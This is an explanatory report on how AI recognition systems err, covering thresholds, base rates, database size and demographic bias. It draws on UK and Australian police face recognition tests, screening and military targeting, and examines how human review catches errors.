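# Errors in AI recognition for high-stakes decisions, and how well human checking catches them

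## Recognition systems, their two kinds of error, and how the errors are counted

An image recognition system is a computer program that identifies what or who is in a picture. Police forces use these systems to look for suspects, hospitals to find tumours on scans, airports to detect weapons in luggage, and armed forces to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. According to POST, the UK Parliament's office for science and technology, police cameras in England and Wales scanned 4.6 million faces during 2024, and police also ran 252,798 face searches on images collected after an incident.

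These programs make two kinds of error. A false positive is a report of a target (a match, a tumour, a weapon) that is not there. A false negative, or miss, is a failure to report a target that is there. A false positive can lead police to jail an innocent person or doctors to biopsy a healthy patient, while a miss can leave a cancer to grow or let a gun through a checkpoint. The usual safeguard is a person who checks the output. How much this person can achieve depends heavily on the number of errors of each kind and how it compares with the number of correct reports.

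### Four recognition tasks

Detection means locating a particular kind of thing in an image, such as a face in a crowd, a nodule in a lung, or a knife among clothes. Classification means assigning an image, or part of one, to a category, such as benign or malignant, truck or tank. A single classification mistake can count as two errors. A program that labels a truck as a tank makes a false positive for tanks and a false negative for trucks.

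The other two tasks concern identity. In one-to-one comparison, the program judges whether two images show the same person, as when a border gate compares a traveller's face with a passport photo. In one-to-many search, it compares one face, the probe, with every face in a database and returns the most similar. The Federation of American Scientists calls one-to-one comparison "verification" and one-to-many search "identification" in *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

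Real systems often chain these tasks. A face search begins with detection, so if the detector misses a face, that face is never compared and the search misses the person, as it would if the comparison had failed.

### From an image to a score, and from a score to a decision

*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how a system recognizes faces. The system finds the face in a photograph and aligns it. A neural network then converts the face into a list of numbers called a template. The system compares two templates and produces a similarity score. If the score reaches a chosen value, called the threshold, the system reports that the faces belong to the same person; otherwise, it reports that they belong to different people.

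The network acquires its templates from examples. As the Federation of American Scientists describes the training, developers show the network pairs of photographs and adjust its parameters, typically tens of millions of them. When a pair shows the same person, the adjustment raises the score. When it shows two people, the adjustment lowers it. The result is a general way of describing faces, which also works on people whose photographs played no part in the training. Many detectors and classifiers for scans, bags and vehicles have the same last step: the network produces a number for "tumour" or "weapon", and a threshold turns the number into a report or into silence. (Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, can skip the score altogether, and they can also describe things that the image does not support.)

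The system's owner, not the network, sets the threshold, and Grother treats that choice as a matter of policy. A small change in the threshold can greatly change the number of false positives. For one older face search algorithm, NIST lists four thresholds: 2.987, 3.132, 3.238 and 3.358. In searches for white men who were not in the database, these gave false positives in 30%, 3%, 0.3% and 0.03% of cases, so raising the threshold by about 12% cut false positives a thousandfold.

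The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare photographs of members of Congress with a set of mugshots, and got 28 false matches. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default threshold of 80%, while Amazon's documentation recommended 99% for police work. The ACLU answered that a product with inaccurate defaults and little guidance was itself the danger, and both points can be valid. An error rate applies to a program at a particular threshold, so a rate reported without the threshold is of little use for predicting how many errors a police force will get.

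### The four outcomes and the rates built on them

Each item either contains a target or does not, and the system either reports one or does not, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Target present | Target absent |
|---|---|---|
| System reports a target | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| System reports nothing | false negative (FN), a miss | true negative (TN) |

The common measures are ratios of these counts:

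- sensitivity = TP ÷ (TP + FN), the share of real targets that the system reports
- specificity = TN ÷ (TN + FP), the share of non-targets that it correctly leaves unreported
- false positive rate = FP ÷ (TN + FP), which equals 1 − specificity
- precision = TP ÷ (TP + FP), the share of reports that are correct; doctors call it positive predictive value

Prevalence is the share of real targets among everything examined, (TP + FN) divided by the total.

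Face recognition has its own names for some of these. In live recognition, cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* defines a true positive identification rate, which is sensitivity for people on the watchlist, and a false positive identification rate for people not on it. For one-to-one comparison, Grother uses the false match rate, the share of comparisons between different people that reach the threshold, and the false non-match rate, the share of same-person comparisons that fall below it.

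Much of the confusion in public argument comes from dividing errors by different totals. POST reports that 2,067 of 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live cameras in 2024–25 were true, and puts the false positive rate at 0.0003%. The other ten alerts were false. Dividing those ten by the number of alerts gives about 0.5%, while dividing them by about 3.3 million scanned faces gives 0.0003%. A person stopped in the street has reason to care about the share of alerts that are false, while someone deciding whether to walk past the camera may care more about the share of scanned faces that trigger a false alert.

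Neither ratio includes misses. A record of alerts cannot show how many wanted people walked past without triggering one, so sensitivity has to be measured in tests where the testers know who is present. A low count of false alerts is not evidence that a system finds wanted people, because the system may just have a high threshold.

### A worked example: one million faces

Suppose that cameras scan 1,000,000 faces, and that 50 of them belong to wanted people. The system has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.01%, or one in 10,000. (These numbers are invented, to keep the arithmetic simple.)

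The system reports 45 of the 50 wanted people (90%) and misses 5. It wrongly reports only one in 10,000 of the other 999,950 people, but that makes about 100 false alerts. The police therefore receive about 145 alerts, of which 45 are right. Precision is 45 ÷ 145, or about 31%, so more than two in three alerts point to the wrong person.

If the crowd contained 5 wanted people instead of 50, with the same cameras, software and threshold, the system would find 4.5 of them on average. The number of innocent people would barely change, so there would still be about 100 false alerts, and precision would fall to 4.5 ÷ 104.5, or about 4%. An officer who learned from the first crowd that about one alert in three is correct would greatly overestimate how often alerts are correct in the second.

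The general relation is easiest to see in odds:

odds that a report is correct = odds that an item is a target × (sensitivity ÷ false positive rate)

With 50 wanted people in a million, the starting odds are about 1 to 20,000. The ratio of sensitivity to false positive rate is 0.9 ÷ 0.0001, or 9,000. Multiplying the two gives odds of 0.45 to 1 that an alert is correct, which is again a probability of 31%. An alert is strong evidence because it multiplies the odds by 9,000, but the starting odds are so low that the alert is still more likely to be wrong than right. With 5 wanted people, the starting and final odds are both ten times lower.

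A laboratory test can hide this effect. If half the faces in a test set belonged to people on the watchlist, the same system would show a precision of 99.99%. Precision measured at one prevalence therefore does not carry over to another. Sensitivity and specificity carry over better if the images in use resemble those in the test. Together with the prevalence, they determine the expected precision.

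Overall accuracy, the share of all items that the system gets right, is misleading when targets are rare. The system in the example handles about 999,895 of the million faces correctly, or 99.99%. A system that never raised an alert would score higher, with about 999,950 correct, but would find none of the targets.

### What moving the threshold does

Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases misses. The table extends the invented example to four settings of the same system.

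| Threshold | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Wanted people found (of 50) | Missed | False alerts | Precision | Precision with 5 wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 96% | 0.1% | 48 | 2 | 1,000 | 5% | 0.5% |
| middle | 90% | 0.01% | 45 | 5 | 100 | 31% | 4% |
| high | 80% | 0.001% | 40 | 10 | 10 | 80% | 29% |
| very high | 60% | 0.0001% | 30 | 20 | 1 | 97% | 75% |

The best setting depends on what an alert and a miss each lead to. Going from the low setting to the middle one spares 900 innocent people an alert but misses 3 more wanted people, so 300 false alerts are avoided for each additional miss. The next step up spares 90 and misses 5 more, or 18 for each miss. The last spares 9 and misses 10 more, which is less than one for each. Eighteen false alerts may be acceptable to find one more violent offender if an alert means that an officer glances at a photograph for ten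 seconds, but may not be if it means an armed stop. In cancer screening, where a false positive usually brings further tests and a miss may be fatal, people reasonably accept far more false positives for each target found than they would before an air strike.

A better algorithm separates the scores of targets and non-targets more cleanly, so it misses fewer targets at any given false positive rate. Moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. A reported percentage cut in false positives should therefore come with the sensitivity before and after, to show whether the system also began missing more targets.

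### Why larger databases produce more false matches

The example counted one chance of a false alert for each passer-by. In a one-to-many search, though, the program compares each face with everybody in the database, and every comparison is another opportunity for a stranger's face to come out similar enough. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the standard model. Let FMR be the false match rate for a single comparison and N the number of people in the database. The chance that one comparison with a stranger does not produce a false match is 1 − FMR. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that none of the N comparisons does so is (1 − FMR) multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one false match, the false positive identification rate or FPIR, is what remains:

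FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

When FMR is much smaller than 1/N, this is roughly N × FMR, so a database ten times the size gives about ten times as many false matches.

Grother applies the formula to a casino with a list of 500 known cheats and a false match rate of one in a million. Each honest visitor has a chance of 500 in a million, or one in 2,000, of matching somebody on the list. With 10,000 visitors, the casino gets 5 false alerts a day. The same false match rate applied to larger databases gives the following.

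| People in the database | Chance that a search for an absent person gives a false match | Average number of false matches per search |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05% | 0.0005 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 16,500,000 | over 99.99% | 16.5 |

The last row corresponds to the size of the UK's Police National Database, which holds over 16.5 million facial records, according to POST. An error rate of one in a million may be negligible for unlocking a phone, but it would produce more than a dozen wrong people in every search of a database that size. To bring the chance of a false match in a search back down to one in 10,000, the owner would need a threshold at which strangers match about six times in a trillion comparisons, and the system would then miss more true matches.

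The model treats a search as N separate comparisons, but a large minority of search algorithms do not work that way. NIST notes that some of them adjust the scores so that the false positive rate stays about constant as the database grows. The model also assumes one false match rate for everybody, which is often untrue, and an average rate would hide the differences between groups. Grother gives a simplified case. A database holds 20,000 people from one group, where two different people falsely match once in 100,000 comparisons, and 80,000 from another, where they do so once in 10 million. There are no false matches across the groups. A thousand searches from each group then produce about 200 false positives in the smaller group and 8 in the larger.

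A larger database also contains more people who happen to resemble the person in the probe photograph, so, as NIST observes, the scores of the wrong candidates tend to rise. The false matches from a search of millions are the closest lookalikes among those millions, and the resemblance that gave them high scores may also make them hard for a human reviewer to reject.

### Searches that always return somebody

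Many investigative searches don't use a score threshold to decide which candidates to report. NIST (2019) calls a search "identification" when the threshold is above zero, and "investigation" when the threshold is zero and the program returns a fixed number of candidates whatever their scores. According to POST, live camera systems in the UK discard matches that score below the threshold, whereas a retrospective search of the Police National Database lists the most similar images for an operator to verify.

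Grother illustrates the difference with a search whose eight best scores run from 3.142 down to 0.016. The system returns one candidate if the threshold is 3.0, but a fixed list of eight also includes the candidate at 0.016, which the program scored as barely similar to the probe. Unless the database holds several photographs of the same person, at least seven of the eight must be wrong.

If the person in the probe photograph is not in the database, all eight candidates are wrong, but the list looks the same as it would if the person were there. Grother puts the algorithm's false alarm rate in this situation at 100%, so whether the whole search ends in a false positive depends on the human reviewer. The program always returns a list because a poor photograph can push the right person's score well below any sensible threshold, and a list gives an investigator the chance to find that person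 in fifth place. But this means the program cannot return an empty answer, so the reviewer has to decide when none of the candidates match.

A search with a threshold misses the right person when their score falls below it, while a search that returns a fixed list misses them when they rank below the last candidate anyone examines. NIST therefore writes the miss rate as a function of the database size, the number of candidates examined and the threshold. Examining more candidates reduces misses but gives the reviewer more wrong faces to check.

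In practice, an operator can also turn a threshold search into a list of candidates by lowering the threshold. Grother describes a search, modelled on Clearview AI's product, whose two best scores are 43.1 and 42.8. With the threshold at 45, it returns nothing. If the operator lowers the threshold to 42, the search returns two people for the police to investigate, although the evidence has not changed.

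### Why a score of 93% is not a 93% chance

In 2024 Florida police arrested Robert Dillon after a face search on surveillance images of a man who had approached a child in a restaurant. Police said the system had returned a 93% match, according to News4JAX's *Fort Myers man sues Jax Beach police, JSO* (2026). Dillon is now suing, and ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) argues on his behalf that such a number measures how similar two templates are, not how likely it is that two photographs show the same person. The complaint presents only Dillon's side, but the technical literature agrees with it on this point.

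Developers choose the scale of their algorithms' scores. Grother compares four algorithms on photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One gave a score of 6803.72 and another gave 0.4118. Both were strong matches, because fewer than 5 in 10 million comparisons of different people would score so high. Two older algorithms gave 2521 and 0.562, and both failed to match the photographs. So a score of 0.562 from one algorithm was weaker evidence of a match than 0.4118 from another. A developer can rescale any of these scores to run from 0 to 100 and add a percentage sign, but this adds no information about identity.

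Matches with the same score can have different probabilities of being correct, even when the score's error rates are known, because the probability also depends on who is in the database. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 90% of comparisons between two photographs of the same person score 93% or more, and that one in a million comparisons of different people do. If the suspect is among the 1,000,000 people in the database, a search yields on average 0.9 correct matches and 1 false match at that level, so a match has about a 47% chance of being correct. With 10,000,000 people in the database, the search yields 10 false matches on average, and the chance drops to 8%. If the suspect is not in the database, the chance is zero. If the police think there is an even chance that he is among the million, it is 31%.

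Other evidence also changes the probability. The complaint says Dillon lived more than 300 miles from the restaurant, while the suspect was supposedly a regular customer there. Facts like these, which no template contains, should change an investigator's estimate substantially.

Developers can improve a score by calibrating it, which means adjusting it on known cases until about 93% of the items that score 93% are targets. Some medical classifiers aim for this. But the calibration holds only for the kind of images and the prevalence of targets used to set it, so a score calibrated in a clinic full of sick patients will overstate the risk in a healthy population. The Federation of American Scientists cautions that the confidence levels some face recognition systems return may not correspond to the true probability of a match.

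### Four ways to place a person in the process

It matters which of the two kinds of error a human reviewer can see. Organisations arrange human review in four main ways, sometimes combining them.

In the first arrangement, the reviewer examines only the items that the machine has flagged. Live face recognition works this way: an alert goes to officers near the camera, who decide what to do. In the example above, the reviewer checks 145 faces instead of a million. Suppose that the reviewer rejects 90 of the 100 false alerts and confirms 40 of the 45 true ones. Precision rises from 31% to 80%. But the reviewer never sees the 5 wanted people whom the machine missed, and wrongly dismisses 5 more, so the combined sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%. Reviewing only flagged items can remove false positives but cannot recover a miss. Checking a candidate list after a face search is a variant of this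 arrangement, in which the reviewer chooses among several flagged faces or rejects them all.

A reviewer can instead examine every image in full, with the software's marks visible. A radiologist reads the whole mammogram with circles around the places the software flags as suspicious, and a screener sees each bag with a box around any possible weapon. The reviewer could then correct both kinds of error, by dismissing a wrong mark or by noticing a target the software missed. This saves little labour, because someone still looks at every image, and it works only to the extent that the reviewer keeps searching the unmarked parts as carefully as before.

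In a third arrangement, the person and the machine each judge the image without seeing the other's result, and a rule fixed in advance combines their judgments. The rule may accept a report from either, which finds more targets but lets in more false positives, or require both to agree, which does the opposite. It may also send disagreements to another reader. If the person and the machine each miss 10% of targets, and their misses are independent (they coincide no more often than chance), the pair misses only 1% under the "either" rule. If they tend to miss the same difficult cases, the pair misses more, up to the 10% that either would miss alone.

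Sorting by risk uses the machine's score to decide how much human attention each item gets. In breast screening, a clinic might have one radiologist read scans with low scores and two read those with high scores, or it might move high-scoring scans to the front of the queue. A person may still see every scan, but a cancer with a low score gets the least scrutiny. In a stricter version, no person sees the lowest-scoring group. The score is then the final decision for those items, so the threshold between the groups needs as much scrutiny as one that triggers an arrest.

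## Error rates measured in tests and in use

Published error rates for recognition systems come from tests or from records of use. Testers know who or what is in each image, so they can count both false positives and misses, but their images are often better than those the system gets in service. Records of use reflect real conditions but leave out most misses, because usually nobody knows who or what is in each image.

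### Live cameras in Western Australia and London

Between 22 June and 31 October 2026, police in Western Australia used face recognition cameras on or near marked vehicles to compare passers-by with a list of people of interest. The list held about 4,000 people, according to Biometric Update's *Western Australia’s LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*. The Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* reports that all 100 deployments together scanned 1,380,882 faces and produced 292 alerts, 9 of them incorrect. The force gives the error rate as 0.00065%, which is the share of scanned faces that led to an incorrect alert, but 3.1% of the alerts were incorrect.

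*A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, discussed this difference during the trial, when the force had reported about 905,000 faces scanned, 209 alerts and 8 errors. The article argues that police should publish false alerts as a share of faces scanned and as a share of alerts, along with the interventions that followed and any errors discovered later. The table shows the Australian results alongside the London results that POST reported.

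| Deployment | Faces | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts as a share of faces | False alerts as a share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia, first week | 130,000 | 33 | 2 | 0.0015% | 6.1% |
| Western Australia, first three months | 905,000 | 209 | 8 | 0.0009% | 3.8% |
| Western Australia, whole trial | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |
| London, 2024–25 | about 3.3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |

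Nine or ten errors are too few to give a precise rate. Allowing for chance, the share of alerts that were errors could be anywhere between about 1.4% and 6% for the Australian force, and between 0.2% and 0.9% for the London force. These ranges don't overlap, so the difference between the two forces is probably real.

Most of the difference between London and Western Australia in the share of alerts that were false need not come from the software. London's share was about a sixth of Western Australia's, but it had about half as many false alerts per scanned face. The remaining factor of three reflects how often people on the list turned up. London's police got an alert for roughly every 1,600 faces and Western Australia's for every 4,700. At the Perth Royal Show, the cameras scanned 223,749 faces and raised only 15 alerts, or one for every 15,000 faces. At the trial's average rate of false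 alerts per face, one or two of those 15 would be false, or about 10%.

Neither force's figures include the listed people who walked past without triggering an alert, and the police cannot go back and count them. The Australian system pixelates the face of anyone who triggers no alert and deletes the data immediately, and POST describes the same automatic deletion in the UK. Deletion protects the privacy of people the police are not looking for, but it also removes the images that someone could have checked for misses.

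The published Australian totals are compatible with very different sensitivities. The cameras raised 283 correct alerts. If they caught 90% of the listed people who passed, they missed about 31. If they caught half, they missed 283. The force says it uses a conservative threshold to reduce incorrect alerts, which, other things being equal, increases misses. To estimate sensitivity, a force could put volunteers on the list, send them past the cameras in a crowd, and count how many trigger an alert.

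A trial can be too small to reveal a system's errors. In November 2025 two police forces managed a facial recognition trial for the UK's Immigration Enforcement at the port of Holyhead. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition* reported that the cameras scanned about 7,500 faces over eight deployments and raised no false alerts. With a sample of that size, the true false-alert rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 2,500, about 60 times the Australian rate.

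Longer lists also produce more false matches. The National Physical Laboratory (2023), the UK's measurement institute, tested software made by the Japanese company NEC and used by police in London and South Wales. Computer Weekly reported that, at a threshold of 0.6, the laboratory found false matches for one person in 6,000 with a list of 10,000 faces and one in 60,000 with a list of 1,000. A list ten times as long therefore gave ten times as many false matches, as the formula in the previous section predicts. According to ID Tech, there was one false positive in the test at a threshold of 0.62 and none at 0.64.

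London police recorded a false positive rate of about one face in 330,000 in 2024–25, which is lower than either test figure. False positive rates are therefore not always higher in use than in tests. But the police count also depends on how officers classify an alert when they cannot reach the person to check.

### Testing the algorithm behind the Police National Database

UK police run about 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody images, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on this system. The searches use version 5.5 of Cognitec's software. The most detailed public account of how errors vary with the threshold and the person in the photograph covers this software.

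*Facial Recognition Technologies* (National Physical Laboratory, 2025) reports a test using photographs from 401 volunteers recruited through acting agencies and the police cadets. The photographs were custody-style portraits and smartphone snapshots or selfies. The testers searched them against about 180,000 real custody images, about 30,000 from each of six groups (Asian, Black and white women and men). They ran 3,513 searches with another photograph of the volunteer in the database, to measure sensitivity, and 3,914 without one, to measure false positives.

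Without a threshold, the correct person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches and second in two more. In the remaining search, the software could not process the photograph. The volunteers included a pair of identical twins, and the software never mistook one for the other. But a search without a threshold always returns somebody, so these results don't show what happens when the person searched for is absent. To test that, the laboratory tried five thresholds.

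| Threshold | Correct person found | False positives, all searches | White subjects | Asian subjects | Black subjects | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

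The false positive columns show the share of searches that returned at least one wrong candidate above the threshold when the person being searched for was absent. At a threshold of 0.80, this happened in roughly 10% of searches for Black women and 0.4% of searches for Black men. The rate was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over.

Chance does not explain the differences between ethnic groups, but their exact size is uncertain. White volunteers account for about 1,600 of the 3,914 searches, so their rate of 0.04% amounts to about one false positive. If there had been two, the ratio between Black and white subjects would have halved. The press claim that the software wrongly matched Black women "almost 100 times" as often as white women is uncertain for the same reason. It divides 9.9% by 0.1%, and the standard error of the 0.1% figure is as large as the figure.

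At a threshold of 0.90, the software produced no false positives for any group, but the difference in misses between groups grew. It found the correct person in 97.9% of searches for Asian volunteers, 91.3% for white volunteers and 86.9% for Black volunteers (83.0% for Black men). A police force that reports no bias in false positives at a high threshold may still have a system that misses people in some groups more often.

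A false positive in these searches can make someone in the database a suspect in a crime that another person committed. Who is wrongly matched depends on both the software and whose photographs the police submit. The laboratory estimated the effect of whose photographs are submitted by weighting the searches to match arrests in England and Wales. At a threshold of 0.70, counting only the top candidate, it got the following shares.

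| Group | Share of arrests | Share of wrong top candidates |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

Black women account for 1% of arrests but would make up 9% of the wrong candidates. White men would still be the largest group, because police search for them most. These shares assume the laboratory's balanced database. The real database likely has more white faces, which would probably increase white people's share of the wrong candidates.

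The test database was also about a hundredth the size of the real one. The formula in the previous section implies that a 1% chance of a false match in a search of 180,000 images becomes about a 65% chance in a search of 19 million, unless the software adjusts its scores for database size. So the percentages in the table are better for comparing thresholds and groups than for estimating how many innocent people appear in real searches.

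### The dispute over the threshold

In *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, the policing minister (Jones, 2026) said that the laboratory gave the Home Office its first findings in March 2024 and that ministers learned of the bias that October. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey), which draws on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, reports that police chiefs learned of the problem in September 2024. The council ordered a higher threshold, then reversed the decision the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. A later inspection, as reported in Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, dates the sequence slightly differently, with the council telling chief constables about the higher threshold in November 2024 and lowering it again that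 month.

The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that is about 3,500 searches with a potential match instead of 14,000. According to the council's documents, the change greatly reduced the effect of the bias but seriously harmed operational effectiveness. The police lead for the database later defended the reversal in DESIblitz as the best way to protect the public from people who could cause harm. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of face recognition at the Metropolitan Police, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights, and added that wrong matches take up police time.

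The loss to the police depends on how many of the 10,500 missing results contained the right person, which can't be worked out from the two percentages. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7 in 100 correct matches, while the police lost three-quarters of their results. Perhaps most of the missing results held only wrong people, or perhaps true matches from security cameras score much lower than matches between good photographs, so the higher threshold discarded many of them. Both explanations probably apply. To find out how much each contributed, the police would have to take a sample of old searches that ended in a confirmed identification and check how many of the correct matches scored above the higher threshold.

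The Home Office and the chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police were using. The Home Office said that, at the police's operational setting, the algorithm returns the right person in over 99% of searches for people who are in the database. In the laboratory's table, the algorithm reaches 99% only at thresholds of 0.80 and below, where at least 2.7% of searches for people not in the database gave a false positive. If the Home Office took its figure from the same test, police were using a threshold in the range where the differences between groups were large.

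The Home Office published the findings in December 2025. It conceded that "in a limited set of circumstances" the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include some groups in its results. It argued that no decision rests on the algorithm alone, because a trained operator and then an investigating officer must look at every potential match and seek other evidence. It also said that police had reissued their training and guidance, that it had bought a new algorithm, and that it had asked the police inspectorate to investigate. The laboratory tested only the algorithm, so its report does not show how many wrong candidates the operators reject.

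The Guardian's *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025) reported that the police and crime commissioners, who oversee forces in England and Wales, said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design". The data protection regulator complained in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias until the week before publication, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. In Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, Cognitec replied that several upgrades had improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias. That may well be true, but, as Cognitec itself said, the police were still running an older version.

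In its November 2026 report, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, the inspectorate HMICFRS credited the police with taking steps against the bias but called for more to reduce the risk of wrongful arrest. According to Biometric Update, the inspectors could not be certain whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests, and found that forces often lacked the information to judge how well they used the searches.

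Part of the reason is that few forces check their own searches properly. National rules require each force to audit at least 1% of its search records. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that two forces audited the required number and ten audited more, while seven had no auditor and 22 sent in incomplete information or none. The chiefs' council's documents recorded no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025, though POST links the technology to one in January 2026. Because auditing is so incomplete, a low number of known errors is weak evidence that the error rate is low.

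### The replacement algorithm

The new algorithm comes from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same photographs and number of searches as the test of the Cognitec software, so the two tests are directly comparable. The correct person came first in all 3,513 searches for people who were in the database. At any threshold between 3052 and 3981 on Idemia's scale, the software gave no false positives and no misses, so its error rates did not differ between groups.

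Differences between groups appeared outside that range. At a threshold of 2010, 5% of searches for absent people gave a false positive overall, compared with 8.2% for people in their twenties and 2.8% for those aged 42 and over. At a threshold of 7727, the software found the correct person in 97.4% of searches for Asian volunteers, 95.2% for white volunteers and 92.5% for Black volunteers. Among Black volunteers, the figure was 90.2% for women and 95.3% for men. The Cognitec software, at a threshold of 0.90, had missed Black men most often.

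These results are much better than Cognitec's, but police could still see errors. Even with zero false positives in 3,914 searches, the true rate could be about 1 in 1,300, and possibly higher because the photographs came from only 401 people. By the same formula as before, a rate of 1 in 1,300 would rise to about 8% in a database of 19 million. The laboratory also identified the error-free range from the results on these same photographs, so the best range for other photographs may be narrower, higher or lower. It warns that scores can shift with image quality, so the threshold may need adjusting to the images police submit.

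The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test says that the choice of settings will be based on evidence from the laboratory and other sources, and that monitoring will continue during use. The Home Office planned operational tests for early 2026. In November 2026 the inspectorate was still recommending that the Home Office set up the new national system by December 2027, and Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, criticized the police for continuing to search with an algorithm they know to be biased.

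### Which groups get more errors, and where the cameras stand

Face recognition software has consistently performed worse on women than on men and worse on Black people than on white people, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and many programs also do worse on East Asian people. One cause is that the training data has too few examples of some groups, which developers can partly correct by adding more. But researchers do not know which aspects of appearance, such as skin tone or the shape of the face, account for the differences.

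The pattern also varies with the software and the kind of error. The Federation of American Scientists lists older people among the groups with more errors, yet both algorithms in the Police National Database tests gave the fewest false positives for the oldest volunteers. *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (ICO, 2026) records that police in Essex stopped using live face recognition after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias. Essex Police (2026) then described two studies of the algorithm, by the National Physical Laboratory and by researchers at Cambridge. Both found that it correctly identified Black men at a higher rate than any other group, though only the Cambridge study found the difference statistically significant. If two groups contain equal numbers of people on a watchlist, police will stop more of them from the group that the software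 recognizes better, even if it never makes a false match.

An organisation can add to these differences by its choice of where to use the system. Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, used face recognition in its stores from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. The system flagged customers who had done nothing, and staff confronted them, threw some of them out, and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, banned the company from using face recognition in its stores for five years. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the regulator found that false positive rates were higher in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities, and that safeguards were inadequate before the rollout.

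Rite Aid had put the system mostly in neighbourhoods with few white residents, so most false alarms would have involved non-white customers even if error rates had been equal. False positive rates were also higher in those neighbourhoods. The company had also used poor photographs and trained its staff badly. A better algorithm would have lowered the error rate, but it would not have changed the choice of stores or what employees did after an alert.

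### Test photographs and police photographs

Reported error rates for face recognition are lowest when the person cooperates, such as when unlocking a phone or going through a passport check. The person faces the camera in decent light and can try again if the first attempt fails. The Federation of American Scientists summarizes NIST's evaluations as showing about one error in 1,000 attempts at such tasks, depending on conditions. In some evaluations, error rates have roughly halved every two years. For surveillance images, accuracy is much lower and harder to measure, and the differences between demographic groups seem to be larger.

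The National Physical Laboratory's photographs were closer to the first kind. The testers retook smartphone pictures if the face was out of focus or the eyes were closed, and they cropped the images so that the eyes were about 200 pixels apart. For 28 photographs with odd results, they could mark the eyes' positions by hand and search again. The test included hats, sunglasses and uneven light, but not the blurred and distant faces that police often work with, such as those captured by a shop's security camera or from a passing car.

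A poor photograph mainly increases misses, because blur, shadow or a hood hides details that distinguish faces. It can also increase false positives if an operator lowers the threshold to recover a missed match.

Poor images in the database can be just as much of a problem. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner counted 3,813 images that Police Scotland searched against the Police National Database in 2023–24. Only about 2% of Scottish police searches produced a match, according to Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%*. The commissioner's review found that a sizeable portion of the custody photographs taken between 2019 and 2024 were unusable for these searches. The 2% doesn't measure sensitivity, because many of the people searched for may never have had a custody photograph. Still, when a database contains many unusable photographs,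 the lack of a match is weak evidence that the person isn't in it.

POST reports that the error rate of live systems has risen by up to 9.3% outside test conditions. It does not specify which type of error this refers to, or whether the increase is relative or in percentage points, so the figure is hard to use. POST also reports that crowds, poor images and partly covered faces all reduce accuracy, and that training the software on such images may help.

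### Camouflage and misplaced confidence

Armed forces face the same problem with images of vehicles and buildings, and their opponents also try to make recognition fail. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US military, combines satellite images, drone video and other data to identify possible targets. According to Military Times, Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects with about 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%.

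These percentages describe Maven as it was in 2024 or earlier, and the system has changed since, so they do not measure its present accuracy. They also combine false positives with misses, so the 60% figure does not show how many of the system's reported targets were real.

Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes partly autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting caught less than half of the targets at the front because the rest were camouflaged. He expected it to work better in large offensives against targets in the open. Bad weather also affects accuracy, but an enemy who learns which conditions defeat a system can create them on purpose. An average over ordinary test images is therefore likely to overstate how well the system finds hidden targets. People can similarly hinder face recognition by covering their faces.

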